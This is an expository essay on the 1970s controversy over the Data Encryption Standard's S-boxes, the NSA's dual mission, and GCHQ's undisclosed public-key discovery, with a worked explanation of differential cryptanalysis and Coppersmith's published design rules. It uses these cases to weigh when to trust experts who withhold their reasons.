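# Secret cryptographic knowledge later vindicated: the DES S-boxes, GCHQ's public-key work and the case for trusting withheld reasons

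## What ciphers do, and who designed them in the 1970s

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified computer data. Engineers at IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking service. For years neither would explain how they had chosen certain tables inside the cipher, which led many outsiders to suspect sabotage. One of the IBM designers eventually published the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). The tables protected the cipher against a powerful attack then known to IBM and the NSA but not to the public.

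Anyone deciding in 1977 whether to rely on DES therefore faced withheld reasons, which the experts had but would not disclose. Deference, or believing the experts without seeing their reasons, would have given the right answer about the tables. It is harder to say whether deference was sensible at the time. That depends on how ciphers work and who was then able to judge one.

### Keys, tables and fingerprints

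A cipher uses a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros), to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext that should look like noise to anyone without the key. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) write this as C = S_K(P). The key K selects one scrambling transformation S_K from a large family, the sender applies it to the plaintext P to get the ciphertext C, and a receiver who also has K reverses it.

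Coppersmith's example of why a business would want this is the cash machine. The machine sends a message to a central computer, which checks the customer's balance and sends back permission to pay out. A thief who taps an unprotected line can copy the permission and send it again and again until the machine is empty. (Encryption alone does not quite stop this, since the thief can resend ciphertext without understanding it. Diffie and Hellman's remedy is to attach the date and time before enciphering, so that a stale message gives itself away.)

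DES is a block cipher, an algorithm that uses a secret key to turn a fixed-length block of text into ciphertext. It has 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key. The crudest attack is brute-force search, which means trying every possible key until one turns the ciphertext into readable text. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work, as Landau (2014) points out in *Under the Radar*. DES has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. One machine testing a million keys a second would need roughly 2,300 years to try them all. A million such machines would need about twenty hours, so the safety of a key length depends a good deal on the attacker's budget.

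Brute force puts a ceiling on a cipher's strength. What designers lose sleep over is a shortcut, some regularity in the mathematics that leads to the key with less work than trying them all. In DES the main defence against shortcuts is the S-box (S for substitution), a lookup table that replaces a few input bits with other bits. Here is a made-up one, much smaller than the real thing, with three bits in and two bits out:

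| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 00 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 | 01 |

Suppose the last input bit flips. Going from 000 to 001 changes only the first output bit, 010 to 011 changes nothing, 100 to 101 changes both output bits, and 110 to 111 changes only the second. The effect of the flip depends on the other input bits, which is roughly what cryptographers mean when they call a table non-linear. If the tables in a cipher were linear, the same flip would always have the same effect, and a codebreaker could write the whole cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. According to Coppersmith, the S-boxes are the only non-linear part of DES, so the cipher's security depends heavily on them. There are eight S-boxes, each with six bits in and four bits out, so each has 64 entries. There are 2^256 ways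 to fill in one table of that size. Anyone can look up the eight tables the designers chose, but a reader who has all 512 entries still does not know why the designers chose them.

Nobody could prove that a practical cipher was secure. The one system in common use with such a proof, the one-time pad, needs a random key as long as the message, which is too much key for most purposes. According to Diffie and Hellman, other ciphers traditionally earned their reputations by surviving attack. They also remark that cryptography is unusual in how easily a design can seem to work, because a simple transformation turns legible text into apparent gibberish, and a critic who thinks the meaning is recoverable has the arduous job of showing it. A sensible user's confidence in a cipher therefore depends on who has tried to break it, how hard they tried, and how good they are.

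DES is also a shared-key cipher. Both parties hold the same key, so one has to send it to the other in advance, by courier or registered mail. The number of keys grows quickly, because n people who want to talk privately in pairs need n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key in advance. Each person has two keys, one for enciphering and one for deciphering, and nobody can feasibly work out the deciphering key from the enciphering key. The enciphering key can therefore go into a public directory, where a stranger can use it to send a message that only the key's owner can read. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had reached it some years earlier but told nobody outside the intelligence world.

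A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint that is infeasible to reverse or to match with other data. Diffie and Hellman did not use the term, but they needed something similar, a one-way function from long strings to short ones, and showed how to build one from a block cipher. The user enciphers a fixed, publicly known message, using the data as the key, and publishes the ciphertext. To recover the data, an attacker would have to find a key from a known plaintext and its ciphertext, which a good cipher is designed to prevent. If the cipher's key is longer than its block, the output is shorter than the input.

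A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it break a system that looks sound to others. Diffie and Hellman called a cipher with one a "trap-door cipher" and compared it to a combination lock. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock in seconds, while a skilled locksmith would need hours, and an owner who forgets the combination is no better off than the locksmith. The owner's advantage therefore comes from a secret, not from superior skill. An agency might also read a cipher using an attack that nobody else has found, but it would lose that advantage once someone else found the attack, whereas a backdoor's designer may keep theirs however clever other people are. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman saw little evidence that anyone could build such a cipher, but they still advised readers to bear the possibility in mind when accepting a system "from a possible opponent".

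### Who knew cryptography in 1973

Very few people outside government designed ciphers in the 1970s. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had published a mathematical theory of secrecy in the late 1940s, and Horst Feistel of IBM had developed a cipher called Lucifer. But Lucifer had no obvious buyer until Lloyds Bank asked IBM in 1971 about protecting cash dispensers, according to Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War* (1998), an internal NSA history since declassified. Bruce Schneier therefore exaggerates a little when he recalls, in his 2004 essay *The Legacy of DES*, a field with no professors and no conferences, in which the NSA did all the American research. Diffie and Hellman, who were trying to work in the field at Stanford, complained of "a nearly total government monopoly".

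In "New Directions in Cryptography" (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman wrote that professionals had always been far better at breaking ciphers, but that new kinds of cipher had mostly come from amateurs. They gave the example of the rotor machine, the best-known cipher device of the twentieth century, which four amateurs had invented separately. A secret agency's lead in codebreaking therefore did not guarantee it a lead in invention, but codebreaking was the skill that mattered for judging whether someone else's cipher was safe.

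Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) set standards for the federal government's computers. By the early 1970s it had decided that the government needed one good encryption algorithm for its unclassified data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) records that the bureau advertised for candidates in May 1973, got few responses, and had to advertise again the next year before IBM submitted what became DES. The bureau lacked the skill to judge the submissions itself, so it went to the NSA, and there was hardly anywhere else to go. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, told the same committee's investigators that it regarded the NSA as the only place in government with competent cryptological expertise.

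### One agency, two jobs

The NSA has had two missions from the beginning. It intercepts and reads foreign communications, known as signals intelligence, and protects American ones, formerly known as communications security. The NSA still describes itself this way, but now calls the second mission "cybersecurity." Outsiders are much more familiar with the codebreaking. Landau notes that David Kahn's standard history of cryptography gives fifty pages to the NSA's signals intelligence and ten to its security work.

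This pairing of roles makes the NSA's advice hard to interpret. Suppose the agency certifies a cipher as sound, or recommends a change to it without saying why. An official who wants to protect American banks from Soviet eavesdroppers would do this for a strong cipher, but one who wants to keep reading other people's traffic would do it for a cipher with a flaw that only the NSA could exploit. To the extent that the agency would make the same recommendation in either case, an outsider can't use it to work out which case it is. The agency's competence doesn't help, and may make matters worse, because a more competent agency is also better at hiding a flaw.

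The declassified NSA history says the decision to help NBS was "hardly unanimous". The codebreakers worried that a good American standard would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages the agency wanted to read. The argument for helping was the recent discovery that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and its defence contractors. Frank Rowlett, a veteran American codebreaker, had argued since the Second World War that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's, and his view won. The agency then discussed how to limit the damage to its codebreaking. One idea was that a single influential standard might drive out its competitors and leave the agency with fewer ciphers to worry about. Supporting a public standard therefore served both missions,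 so an outsider who learned that the NSA favoured DES could not have inferred the motive.

Such an agency does sometimes give honest help. Landau reports that the NSA warned IBM in the 1970s that Soviet agents were systematically listening to its executives' conversations on the company's private microwave network, whose signals passed within reach of a Soviet country house on Long Island. This warning was much easier to trust than advice about a cipher, because it is hard to see how the NSA could have gained by inventing it.

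Britain had a similar arrangement. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the country's signals intelligence agency, and for decades its protective side was the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG). CESG began in the 1950s as a separate body, the London Communications Security Agency, which the intelligence historian Richard Aldrich counts as a little-known fourth British secret service. It joined GCHQ in 1969, according to Powerbase's *Government Communications Headquarters*. Chris Ensor, a senior GCHQ official, explained in the Government Security Profession's *GCHQ, the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance* (2014) that when he joined CESG in the late 1980s, its role was still to supply equipment to protect the government's most sensitive secrets, as it had been since the war. Its customers were inside the government, and in the 1970s it had no role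 like the NSA's in advising on a cipher that banks and the public would use.

### What a cipher can safely keep secret

Cryptographers have had a rule about secrecy since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography. His second requirement was that the system must not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security must lie in the choice of key alone and the designer should treat everything else as public. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because armies lose equipment and companies sell it, and a user can replace a compromised key in a minute, whereas replacing a compromised design means replacing every machine.

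Kerckhoffs's principle, which people sometimes overstate, requires only that designers treat a cipher's method as public while creating it. As Petitcolas points out, it does not require them to publish the design, so an agency can follow the principle fully and still keep its ciphers secret.

DES went further than Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because the US government published the whole algorithm in the Federal Register, its official gazette. Anyone could build it, test it and attack it. The government and IBM withheld the reasons for the design, which the principle doesn't require designers to disclose. Users don't need those reasons for the cipher to encrypt well, but the reasons are a large part of their grounds for believing that no shortcut exists, particularly when few outsiders are able to look for shortcuts themselves.

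### Three kinds of secrecy

People use the one word "secrecy" for practices that differ a good deal in what they ask of the public.

An expert may make a claim publicly but keep the reasons secret. IBM and the NSA presented DES as sound without disclosing its design criteria, and banks and government offices had to decide whether to use it anyway. Deferring to the experts is a real option in such cases because they have made a claim that others must act on.

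An expert may instead hide that a discovery exists. GCHQ did this with public-key cryptography, which its mathematicians had in 1973 but the agency disclosed only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Because GCHQ had made no claim, the public did not have to decide whether to believe it. Such a case can show that a closed community was ahead of the open one, and by how long, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to trust that community's claims. The designers of DES both withheld their reasons and hid a discovery. Coppersmith writes that the design reasons stayed unpublished because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

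The third practice is to hide a weakness. Landau recounts that in the 2000s the NSA promoted an algorithm that at least its own codebreakers could break. From outside, such a case can look much like DES, with a published algorithm, an official endorsement and an incomplete explanation. A user cannot tell from the endorsement which of the two cases it is. Trying to break the algorithm might reveal the answer, but in 1977 few people outside the agencies knew how to begin.

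## The suspicion over the DES S-boxes, 1973 to 1978

According to Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, the NSA was reluctant to write a cipher for the National Bureau of Standards because anyone who learned to crack it might learn something about the agency's other ciphers. So the bureau advertised for one. Its first notice drew little response, and it issued a second, *Encryption Algorithms for Computer Data Protection* (1974), on 27 August, with a deadline of 26 September. That was little time to invent a cipher, but IBM submitted one that a team under Walter Tuchman had already developed by reworking Lucifer.

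The bureau published the algorithm for public comment on 17 March 1975, after the NSA had evaluated it, but left out the design criteria. By May, Whitfield Diffie had written a response, *Preliminary Remarks on the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Standard Encryption Algorithm* (Diffie, 1975). He praised the clarity of the description but thought that parts of it suggested "an underlying structure which has yet to appear in print". He asked for the reasons behind the choice, a survey of the rejected submissions, and IBM's own studies of the cipher, of which he had seen two papers. He argued mainly that testing a cipher meant mounting a determined attack on it, and that it would be wasteful for every prospective user to do so. He also wanted anyone who broke the cipher to gain more from announcing the break than from secretly using it.

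Diffie did not mention the NSA or a backdoor. The tone had changed by October, when his colleague Martin Hellman wrote to the bureau that the cipher was probably safe from commercial attackers but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence organisation. His letter was about the short key, and is quoted in *The Data Encryption Standard*, Smid and Branstad's account from the bureau's side of the argument. Within a year Hellman was telling a government meeting that the NSA had "a vested interest in imposing a weak algorithm", and the accusation had grown to include the S-boxes.

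### The designers face their critics

That meeting, which was about the mathematics, was the second of two workshops. At the first, on 30 and 31 August 1976, the National Bureau of Standards had asked outside experts what a machine for trying every key would cost. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) dates the second workshop to 21 and 22 September 1976, and NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* also puts both workshops in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates the second to September 1977, which cannot be right, because the participants debated whether to adopt a standard that the government issued in January 1977. The mistake probably arose because the bureau printed the proceedings in September 1977.

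Forty-two people attended, from universities, companies and government offices. None of them listed the NSA as an employer, so Tuchman did most of the explaining. He said the S-boxes were certainly not random. IBM had chosen them by criteria that made the cipher stronger, then picked the tables needing the smallest circuits from those that passed. When IBM sought approval to export the cipher, it learned that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and the NSA asked it not to reveal them. Hellman asked whether the attacks IBM had tried on its own cipher were classified too, and Tuchman said yes. Instead of giving reasons, IBM said that 17 man-years of analysis, with help from outside consultants, had found no shortcut.

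The Senate committee received a slightly different version of IBM's explanation, in which the sensitive information came from the NSA's tests of the cipher rather than from an export application. Coppersmith mentions only "discussions with NSA". In every version, the agency wanted IBM to keep silent, and IBM did. According to *The EFS DES-Cracker*, a textbook's account of the affair, the company did business worldwide and felt bound to respect the government's wishes.

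People at the meeting disagreed about whether a public standard could keep its design principles secret. The chairman, Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study, thought the principles were irrelevant because the bureau had specified the algorithm completely. A complete specification is enough for a manufacturer to build the cipher, but not for a customer to judge whether to trust it. One such customer, John Scantlin of Lexar, wanted to protect large transfers of money, and he told the meeting that his company knew how the algorithm worked but not why. Robert Morris of Bell Labs thought the cipher was probably the best available, but he was still "shocked by the reluctance to talk about the design of the S-boxes".

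Branstad and colleagues record that most participants nevertheless accepted Tuchman's explanation. The consensus was to adopt DES and keep studying it. A representative of the national commission on electronic funds transfer said that, after attending both workshops, he would recommend it. Even Hellman conceded that DES was probably the best standard then possible, but he insisted that the government declassify the rest. The bureau immediately decided to publish the standard without changes.

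### What the reviewers found in the tables

Hellman, Diffie, Ralph Merkle and others at Stanford wrote up their work in 1976 as *Results of an Initial Attempt to Cryptanalyze the NBS Data Encryption Standard*. These critics and Lexar both pointed to a symmetry in the cipher. If a user flips every bit of the key and the plaintext, every bit of the ciphertext flips too. An attacker who can obtain the encryptions of both a message and its bit-by-bit opposite can therefore rule out two keys with each trial, which reduces the effective key from 56 bits to 55. The workshop's members did not think this mattered much. They would have worried about a method that saved eight or ten bits, but nobody had one.

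The S-boxes were stranger. Each has four rows of sixteen entries, and every row contains each number from 0 to 15 exactly once. Lexar noticed that in the fourth S-box the relation between rows 1 and 2 was the same as the relation between rows 3 and 4. Anyone with the published tables and a pencil can check this. Take an entry from row 1 in binary, swap its first two bits with each other, swap its last two bits with each other, and then flip the two middle bits. The result is the entry below it in row 2. The first four columns go like this:

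| Step | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in row 1 | 0111 (7) | 1101 (13) | 1110 (14) | 0011 (3) |
| After the two swaps | 1011 | 1110 | 1101 | 0011 |
| After flipping the middle bits | 1101 (13) | 1000 (8) | 1011 (11) | 0101 (5) |
| Entry in row 2 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

The recipe works for all sixteen columns, and it also turns row 3 into row 4. There are 384 recipes of this type (reorder the four bits, then flip some of them) and about 2.1 × 10^13 ways to arrange a row. A row filled in at random would match the one above it by some such recipe about once in 54 billion tries, so chance alone did not produce the fourth S-box.

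Lexar found other regularities that looked like good engineering. In every S-box, changing one input bit changes at least two output bits, so a small change in a message spreads quickly. The toy table in the previous section fails this test, since one of its input flips leaves the output unchanged. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography*, quotes Lexar's conclusion that some structures had clearly been added to strengthen the cipher, but that others "appear to weaken the system". Lexar also warned that people are good at finding apparent structure in random data. Scantlin was more pessimistic in person, saying that "the more we carry forward our own analysis, the more uneasy we become."

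Neil Sloane of Bell Labs told the workshop that the regularity of the S-boxes was unacceptable and that the designers should have generated the tables at random. His colleague Morris took "sharp issue" with him, arguing that a well-designed table must beat a random one. The two then published a joint review with their colleague Wyner, *Assessment of the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Federal Data Encryption Standard* (1977). According to Schneier, the Bell Labs team found no actual weakness but warned that the S-boxes might hide a trap door. Both outside reviews found the tables closer to linear than random ones would usually be, which was uncomfortable because the S-boxes are the only non-linear part of the cipher.

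The NSA eventually replied to the Lexar report in written comments, which reached the bureau on 23 June 1977, five months after the government had issued the standard. Branstad and colleagues printed them with the workshop proceedings. (Schneier says the agency disclosed design criteria at the workshop itself.) In the comments, the agency went through Lexar's findings page by page and confirmed that several were deliberate design criteria. For example, no S-box could be linear, and changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits, as did changing the two middle bits together. The agency answered most of the other findings, including the pattern in the fourth S-box, with some version of "interesting structure but no security weakness has been discovered".

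So some of the criteria were public before 1994. The 1977 proceedings included them, with the agency's confirmation, but readers did not know about the attack that would have explained the purpose of the odder ones.

### Why the structure could not settle the question

A designer blocking an attack and a saboteur hiding a backdoor would both choose table entries deliberately, so either would leave tables that look constructed. If visible structure is equally likely in both cases, seeing it should not change an outsider's estimate of the odds. Someone who initially thought a backdoor a tenth as likely as an honest design should still think so. IBM's preference for small circuits could also have produced regularities unrelated to security.

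The lack of a successful attack was weak evidence against a backdoor. If the reviewers had a one-in-five chance of finding an existing backdoor, their failure to find one should have moved the odds of a backdoor from 1:10 to 0.8:10. The one-in-five figure is made up, but it may be too high. The bureau's own briefing paper for the workshop put the number of cryptographic researchers outside the NSA at fewer than fifty, and the reviews took only months.

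An outsider can recognise a defence only against an attack they already know about. Everyone understood why the tables should not be linear, but the rule about the two middle input bits looked arbitrary to anyone who did not know about differential cryptanalysis, the attack it helped to block. A defence against a secret attack tends to look like structure with no apparent purpose, which is what people were afraid of.

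The remedies that the critics proposed would have weakened DES more than they realised. David Kahn, the historian of cryptography, asked why IBM did not pick the S-boxes out of a hat. Others suggested that the bureau, IBM and the IEEE, an engineering society, should each choose a table and combine the three by exclusive-or, which is bit-by-bit addition without carrying. This is a clever guard against sabotage. If even one of the three parties fills in its table at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed to theirs, the combined table is random too, so nobody can have planted a weakness in it. But a random table also has no protection designed into it, and it has practically no chance of meeting even the one-bit rule that the NSA confirmed in 1977. Tuchman correctly told Kahn that IBM's method gave a stronger algorithm, but he could not tell him why.

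### Who changed the tables

Alan Konheim, a mathematician on the IBM team, gave the best-known account of the S-boxes. He recalled that IBM sent them to Washington and got different ones back. His colleague Tuchman flatly denied that the NSA had designed any part of the cipher. The other accounts fall between these two.

| Account | Position | What the NSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Konheim | Member of the IBM team | The S-boxes went to Washington and "came back and were all different" |
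| Tuchman | Head of the IBM development team | The NSA "did not dictate a single wire" |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Staff inquiry with access to classified material, 1978 | "Indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but did not tamper with the design |
| Thomas Johnson | NSA historian, writing for readers with clearances | Worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes |
| Coppersmith | IBM designer who worked on the S-boxes | Gave technical advice |

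Some of the conflict may be about timing. Tuchman told the 1976 workshop that the published algorithm was exactly the one IBM had submitted. Konheim attended and spoke several times, but the proceedings record no objection from him. His story makes sense if it concerns an earlier draft, which would mean that the tables changed before August 1974. It is also unclear whether the NSA sent back new tables or criticisms that led IBM to generate new ones. "Indirectly assisted" fits the criticisms better, but the committee never explained the phrase.

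Johnson's account is harder to reconcile with Tuchman's. Johnson says the NSA had begun work on its own algorithm when a senior official discovered what Tuchman was doing, and that the agency then gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on modifying Lucifer. Tuchman described a much more distant relationship to the workshop, saying that responsibility rested solely with IBM and that it was "only an accident" that the NSA cared about the design principles. Schneier (2009) notes in *Another Recently Released NSA Document* that Johnson's history was a top-secret study, and that the agency released large parts of it, heavily redacted, only after the National Security Archive asked. Johnson was therefore not writing to reassure the public, but as an agency historian he may still have given the NSA too much credit.

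Coppersmith is the only one of the five to set out the design rules in detail, and he worked on the design himself. He writes that the IBM team knew of the attack by 1974 and that this knowledge shaped the S-boxes. The NSA's 1977 comments slightly support his account. The agency guessed that some patterns were "probably" due to the design criteria and that others might come from chip layout or "computer program anomalies", which suggests that somebody else had generated the tables. But the NSA could have chosen this wording deliberately to give that impression, or assigned the comments to staff who had never dealt with IBM.

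It seems safe to conclude that IBM designed the cipher, that the NSA examined it and gave advice that involved the S-boxes, and that the agency then asked IBM to keep quiet. Nobody has published the tables from before and after the trip to Washington, so it remains unclear whether the NSA supplied any entries or rules. If the NSA repaired weak tables, it went out of its way to make a public cipher stronger. It deserves much less credit if IBM had already made the tables strong and the agency only left them alone and kept the secret.

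### The Senate's inspection

In late 1977 the staff of the Senate intelligence committee began a classified study, prompted by the allegations about DES and by reports that the NSA was harassing academic cryptographers. They interviewed people from the NSA, the bureau, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation, IBM and the IEEE, along with other scientists and engineers, and reviewed more than 200 pages of documents. The committee published a four-page summary in April 1978. This was inspection by proxy, in which a trusted third party examines the secret reasons and the public sees only its conclusion. The committee was well placed to do this because its job was to oversee the NSA.

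Those are sensible methods for finding out whether anyone had pressured or overruled IBM, and the committee firmly concluded that no one had. It found that IBM "made all pertinent decisions" and that the NSA had not tampered with the design "in any way". In its summary, the committee was also more open than IBM had been. It told the public that the NSA had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Both statements are easier to believe because they didn't help the official story.

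Interviews and documents are much less useful for finding out whether a table is sound. The committee reported only that the NSA, the agency it was investigating, had certified the algorithm free of statistical and mathematical weaknesses to the best of the NSA's knowledge. The summary mentions no independent test of the S-boxes, and it is hard to see who in government, apart from the NSA, could have run one. Its writers also had a weak grasp of the subject. A footnote wrongly says that the S-box structure "governs the iterative process", when the cipher's sixteen repetitions are a separate feature. The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument over how long a search of all the keys would take, and it reported what most of the scientists it consulted thought. It attached no such warning to its finding about tampering, although a well-hidden backdoor need not have left any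 trace in IBM's files or in the memories of IBM's staff.

The committee added that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board for its transfers of funds. Hellman had offered similar evidence for the other side in 1976, when he said that an important link between New York and Washington would use a special NSA algorithm instead of DES. When experts withhold their reasons for a claim, it is reasonable to judge the claim by what they themselves rely on. The Federal Reserve recommendation suggests that the agency knew of no weakness that the Soviet Union was likely to find. It is weaker evidence against a backdoor, because an agency that believes only it can use the backdoor can recommend the cipher to its own country's central bank without much worry.

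## Differential cryptanalysis and the S-box design rules published in 1994

The attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet about needs two messages, which the attacker chooses so that they differ in a few known bits. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt both under its secret key, then follows the difference between them through the cipher. IBM's designers called this the T attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered it in Israel in the late 1980s, called it differential cryptanalysis. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) set out the attack in full, and in 1994 Coppersmith published the rules that the IBM team had used to resist it. A reader with both texts and the S-boxes can confirm that, with some complications, the odd features that people in the 1970s took for signs of a backdoor help resist the attack as Coppersmith says.

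### One round of DES

DES cuts a 64-bit block into two 32-bit halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. In each round the cipher scrambles a copy of the right half, XORs the result into the left half, and swaps the two. (XOR is short for exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.) The scrambling takes four steps:

1. The cipher expands the 32 bits to 48 by using half of them twice. The first S-box receives bits 32, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the second receives bits 4 to 9, and so on round the ring. Each S-box therefore shares two bits with the neighbour on either side and has only its two middle bits to itself.
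2. It XORs the 48 bits with a round key, which is a selection of 48 of the 56 key bits that changes from round to round.
3. Eight S-boxes each replace six bits with four, which brings the total back to 32.
4. A fixed rearrangement, P, moves the 32 bits around so that the output of each S-box reaches several different S-boxes in the next round.

XORing the same quantity in a second time cancels it, so anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards, whatever the scrambling does. The designers could have put almost anything in the S-boxes and the cipher would still have decrypted properly, which is one reason why correct decryption is little evidence that a cipher is secure.

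### Why the key drops out

Anyone who tries to trace a single message through DES soon gets stuck, because unknown key bits alter the input to every S-box. Two messages get round this. Suppose that the six bits heading for some S-box are a in one message and b in the other, and that k is the matching part of the round key. The S-box receives a XOR k for one message and b XOR k for the other, and the difference between them is

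(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

because the two copies of k cancel. Take a = 000001 and b = 110101, which differ by 110100. If k happens to be 100011, the S-box receives 100010 and 010110, and these still differ by 110100. The attacker knows the difference without knowing k.

The expansion and P only copy bits and move them, so they carry a known difference to a known place. The S-boxes are the obstacle. Their output depends on the actual input, so one input difference can lead to several output differences, but some of these are much commoner than others. The 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs that differ by 110100. For the first S-box of DES, Biham and Shamir's counts work out like this:

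| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs out of 32 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the pairs were spread evenly, each of the sixteen possible output differences would occur for two pairs. Here eight never occur, and 0010, Coppersmith's example, occurs for eight pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 is right one time in four.

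The unevenness also reveals key bits. Suppose the attacker knows a and b from the example above and finds that the outputs differ by 1101. Only four pairs of inputs do that, and a could be either member of each pair, so k has eight possible values instead of 64. A second pair of messages, 100001 and 010101, has the same input difference, but its outputs differ by 0011, which leaves six possible values of k. Only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists, and the attacker can usually tell those two apart by using a pair with some other input difference.

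### The attacker's best pattern

In the full cipher, the attacker sees only the input and the output sixteen rounds later. To attack the last round key this way, they need to know what difference reaches the last rounds. So they guess a chain of differences, round by round, and encrypt pairs of messages until a pair follows it. The chance of a given pair following the chain is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box in it.

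The best chain that Biham and Shamir found starts with two messages whose right halves are identical and whose left halves differ in bits 4, 5, 8, 10 and 11. In the first round the cipher scrambles two identical right halves, gets two identical results, and leaves the difference in the left halves as it was. Then it swaps the halves. In the second round the five-bit difference goes through the scrambling and reaches three neighbouring S-boxes, as 000011 at the first, 110010 at the second and 101100 at the third. The attacker hopes that all three give the same output for both messages, so that the difference vanishes. The chance of this is

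7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1/234.

If it happens, the halves swap again and the two messages once more have identical right halves and the same five-bit difference on the left, so the pattern can repeat. Every other round preserves the pattern with certainty, and each round in between preserves it with probability 1/234. Thirteen rounds contain six of the uncertain ones, so the probability that a pair follows the pattern throughout is (1/234)^6, which is about 2^-47.2, or one pair in 160 trillion.

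Biham and Shamir's thirteen-round chain was at first too short to break all sixteen rounds of DES. Extending it by two rounds multiplies the number of pairs needed by 234, which brought the total to 2^57, more than the number of keys. In 1992 they found a way to get past the first round without needing more pairs. They encrypt messages in batches of 8,192, built so that 4,096 of the pairs in each batch come out of the first round with the right difference, whatever the key is. The chain then covers rounds 2 to 14, and the attacker works back through the last two rounds from the ciphertext. The attack takes about 2^47 chosen messages. The attacker can discard more than 99.9 percent of the ciphertexts immediately, and analyzing the rest takes about as long as 2^37 encryptions.

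Differential cryptanalysis requires far more chosen messages as the number of rounds in DES increases. It breaks an eight-round version with about 2^14 chosen messages, in under two minutes on a personal computer of the time, but requires 2^39 for a fourteen-round version.

### Chosen messages and computing steps

Coppersmith objects that comparing the attack's 2^47 with the 2^56 keys of an exhaustive search makes the attack look more practical than it is, and he is right. An attacker can try keys in private, on as many machines as they can afford, but chosen messages have to be encrypted by the machine that holds the secret key, and its owner has to allow it. The attack needs about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages of eight bytes each, which is more than 10^15 bytes. Encrypting them at a million a second would keep that machine fully occupied for about five years.

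Biham and Shamir point out that the attack is more practical than this suggests. It still works if the owner keeps changing the key, because one good pair reveals whichever key produced it. An attacker with only 2^40 messages, or about thirteen days of work for the machine above, still has roughly a 1 percent chance of success. One success against a bank could be enough, since a single forged transfer can be worth millions of dollars.

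Still, thirteen days of undisturbed access to a bank's encryption machine is a lot to require for a 1 percent chance of success. An eavesdropper who can't choose the messages would need about 2^55 encrypted messages and their plaintexts, which is no useful improvement over exhaustive search. Coppersmith called the attack infeasible, which seems fair for the full sixteen rounds.

### What each design rule blocks

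Coppersmith lists eight rules for the S-boxes and three for P. S-1 only sets the size of the tables at six bits in and four out, the largest size that let all of DES fit on one chip in 1974. Several of the other rules had been public since 1977, though without most of the reasons for them.

| Rule | In plain words | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| S-2 | No output bit is close to an XOR of input bits | Simple equations do not describe the table |
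| S-3 | With the two outermost input bits fixed, the sixteen settings of the other four give sixteen different outputs | A difference in those four bits alone cannot vanish |
| S-4 | Changing one input bit changes at least two output bits | The difference spreads |
| S-5 | Changing both middle input bits changes at least two output bits | The difference spreads |
| S-6 | Changing the first two input bits but not the last two always changes the output | A difference cannot vanish in two neighbouring S-boxes |
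| S-7 | For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs share an output difference | Each S-box on the chain costs a factor of at least four |
| S-8 | The order of the S-boxes makes it unlikely that a difference vanishes in three neighbours | The best remaining chain is improbable |
| P-1 | Two output bits of each S-box go to middle positions in the next round and two go to shared positions | The shared positions feed two S-boxes each |
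| P-2 | The four output bits of an S-box reach six different S-boxes | Two changed bits cannot land on the same S-box |
| P-3 | If S-box A feeds a middle bit of S-box B, then B feeds no middle bit of A | A chain cannot get by with one S-box per round |

The rules work together to reduce the attacker's chance of success. Coppersmith calls an S-box active in a round if the two messages give it different inputs. An inactive S-box doesn't reduce that chance, because equal inputs always give equal outputs. S-7 limits how likely any particular output difference is for an active S-box, and most of the other rules force the attack to involve more active S-boxes.

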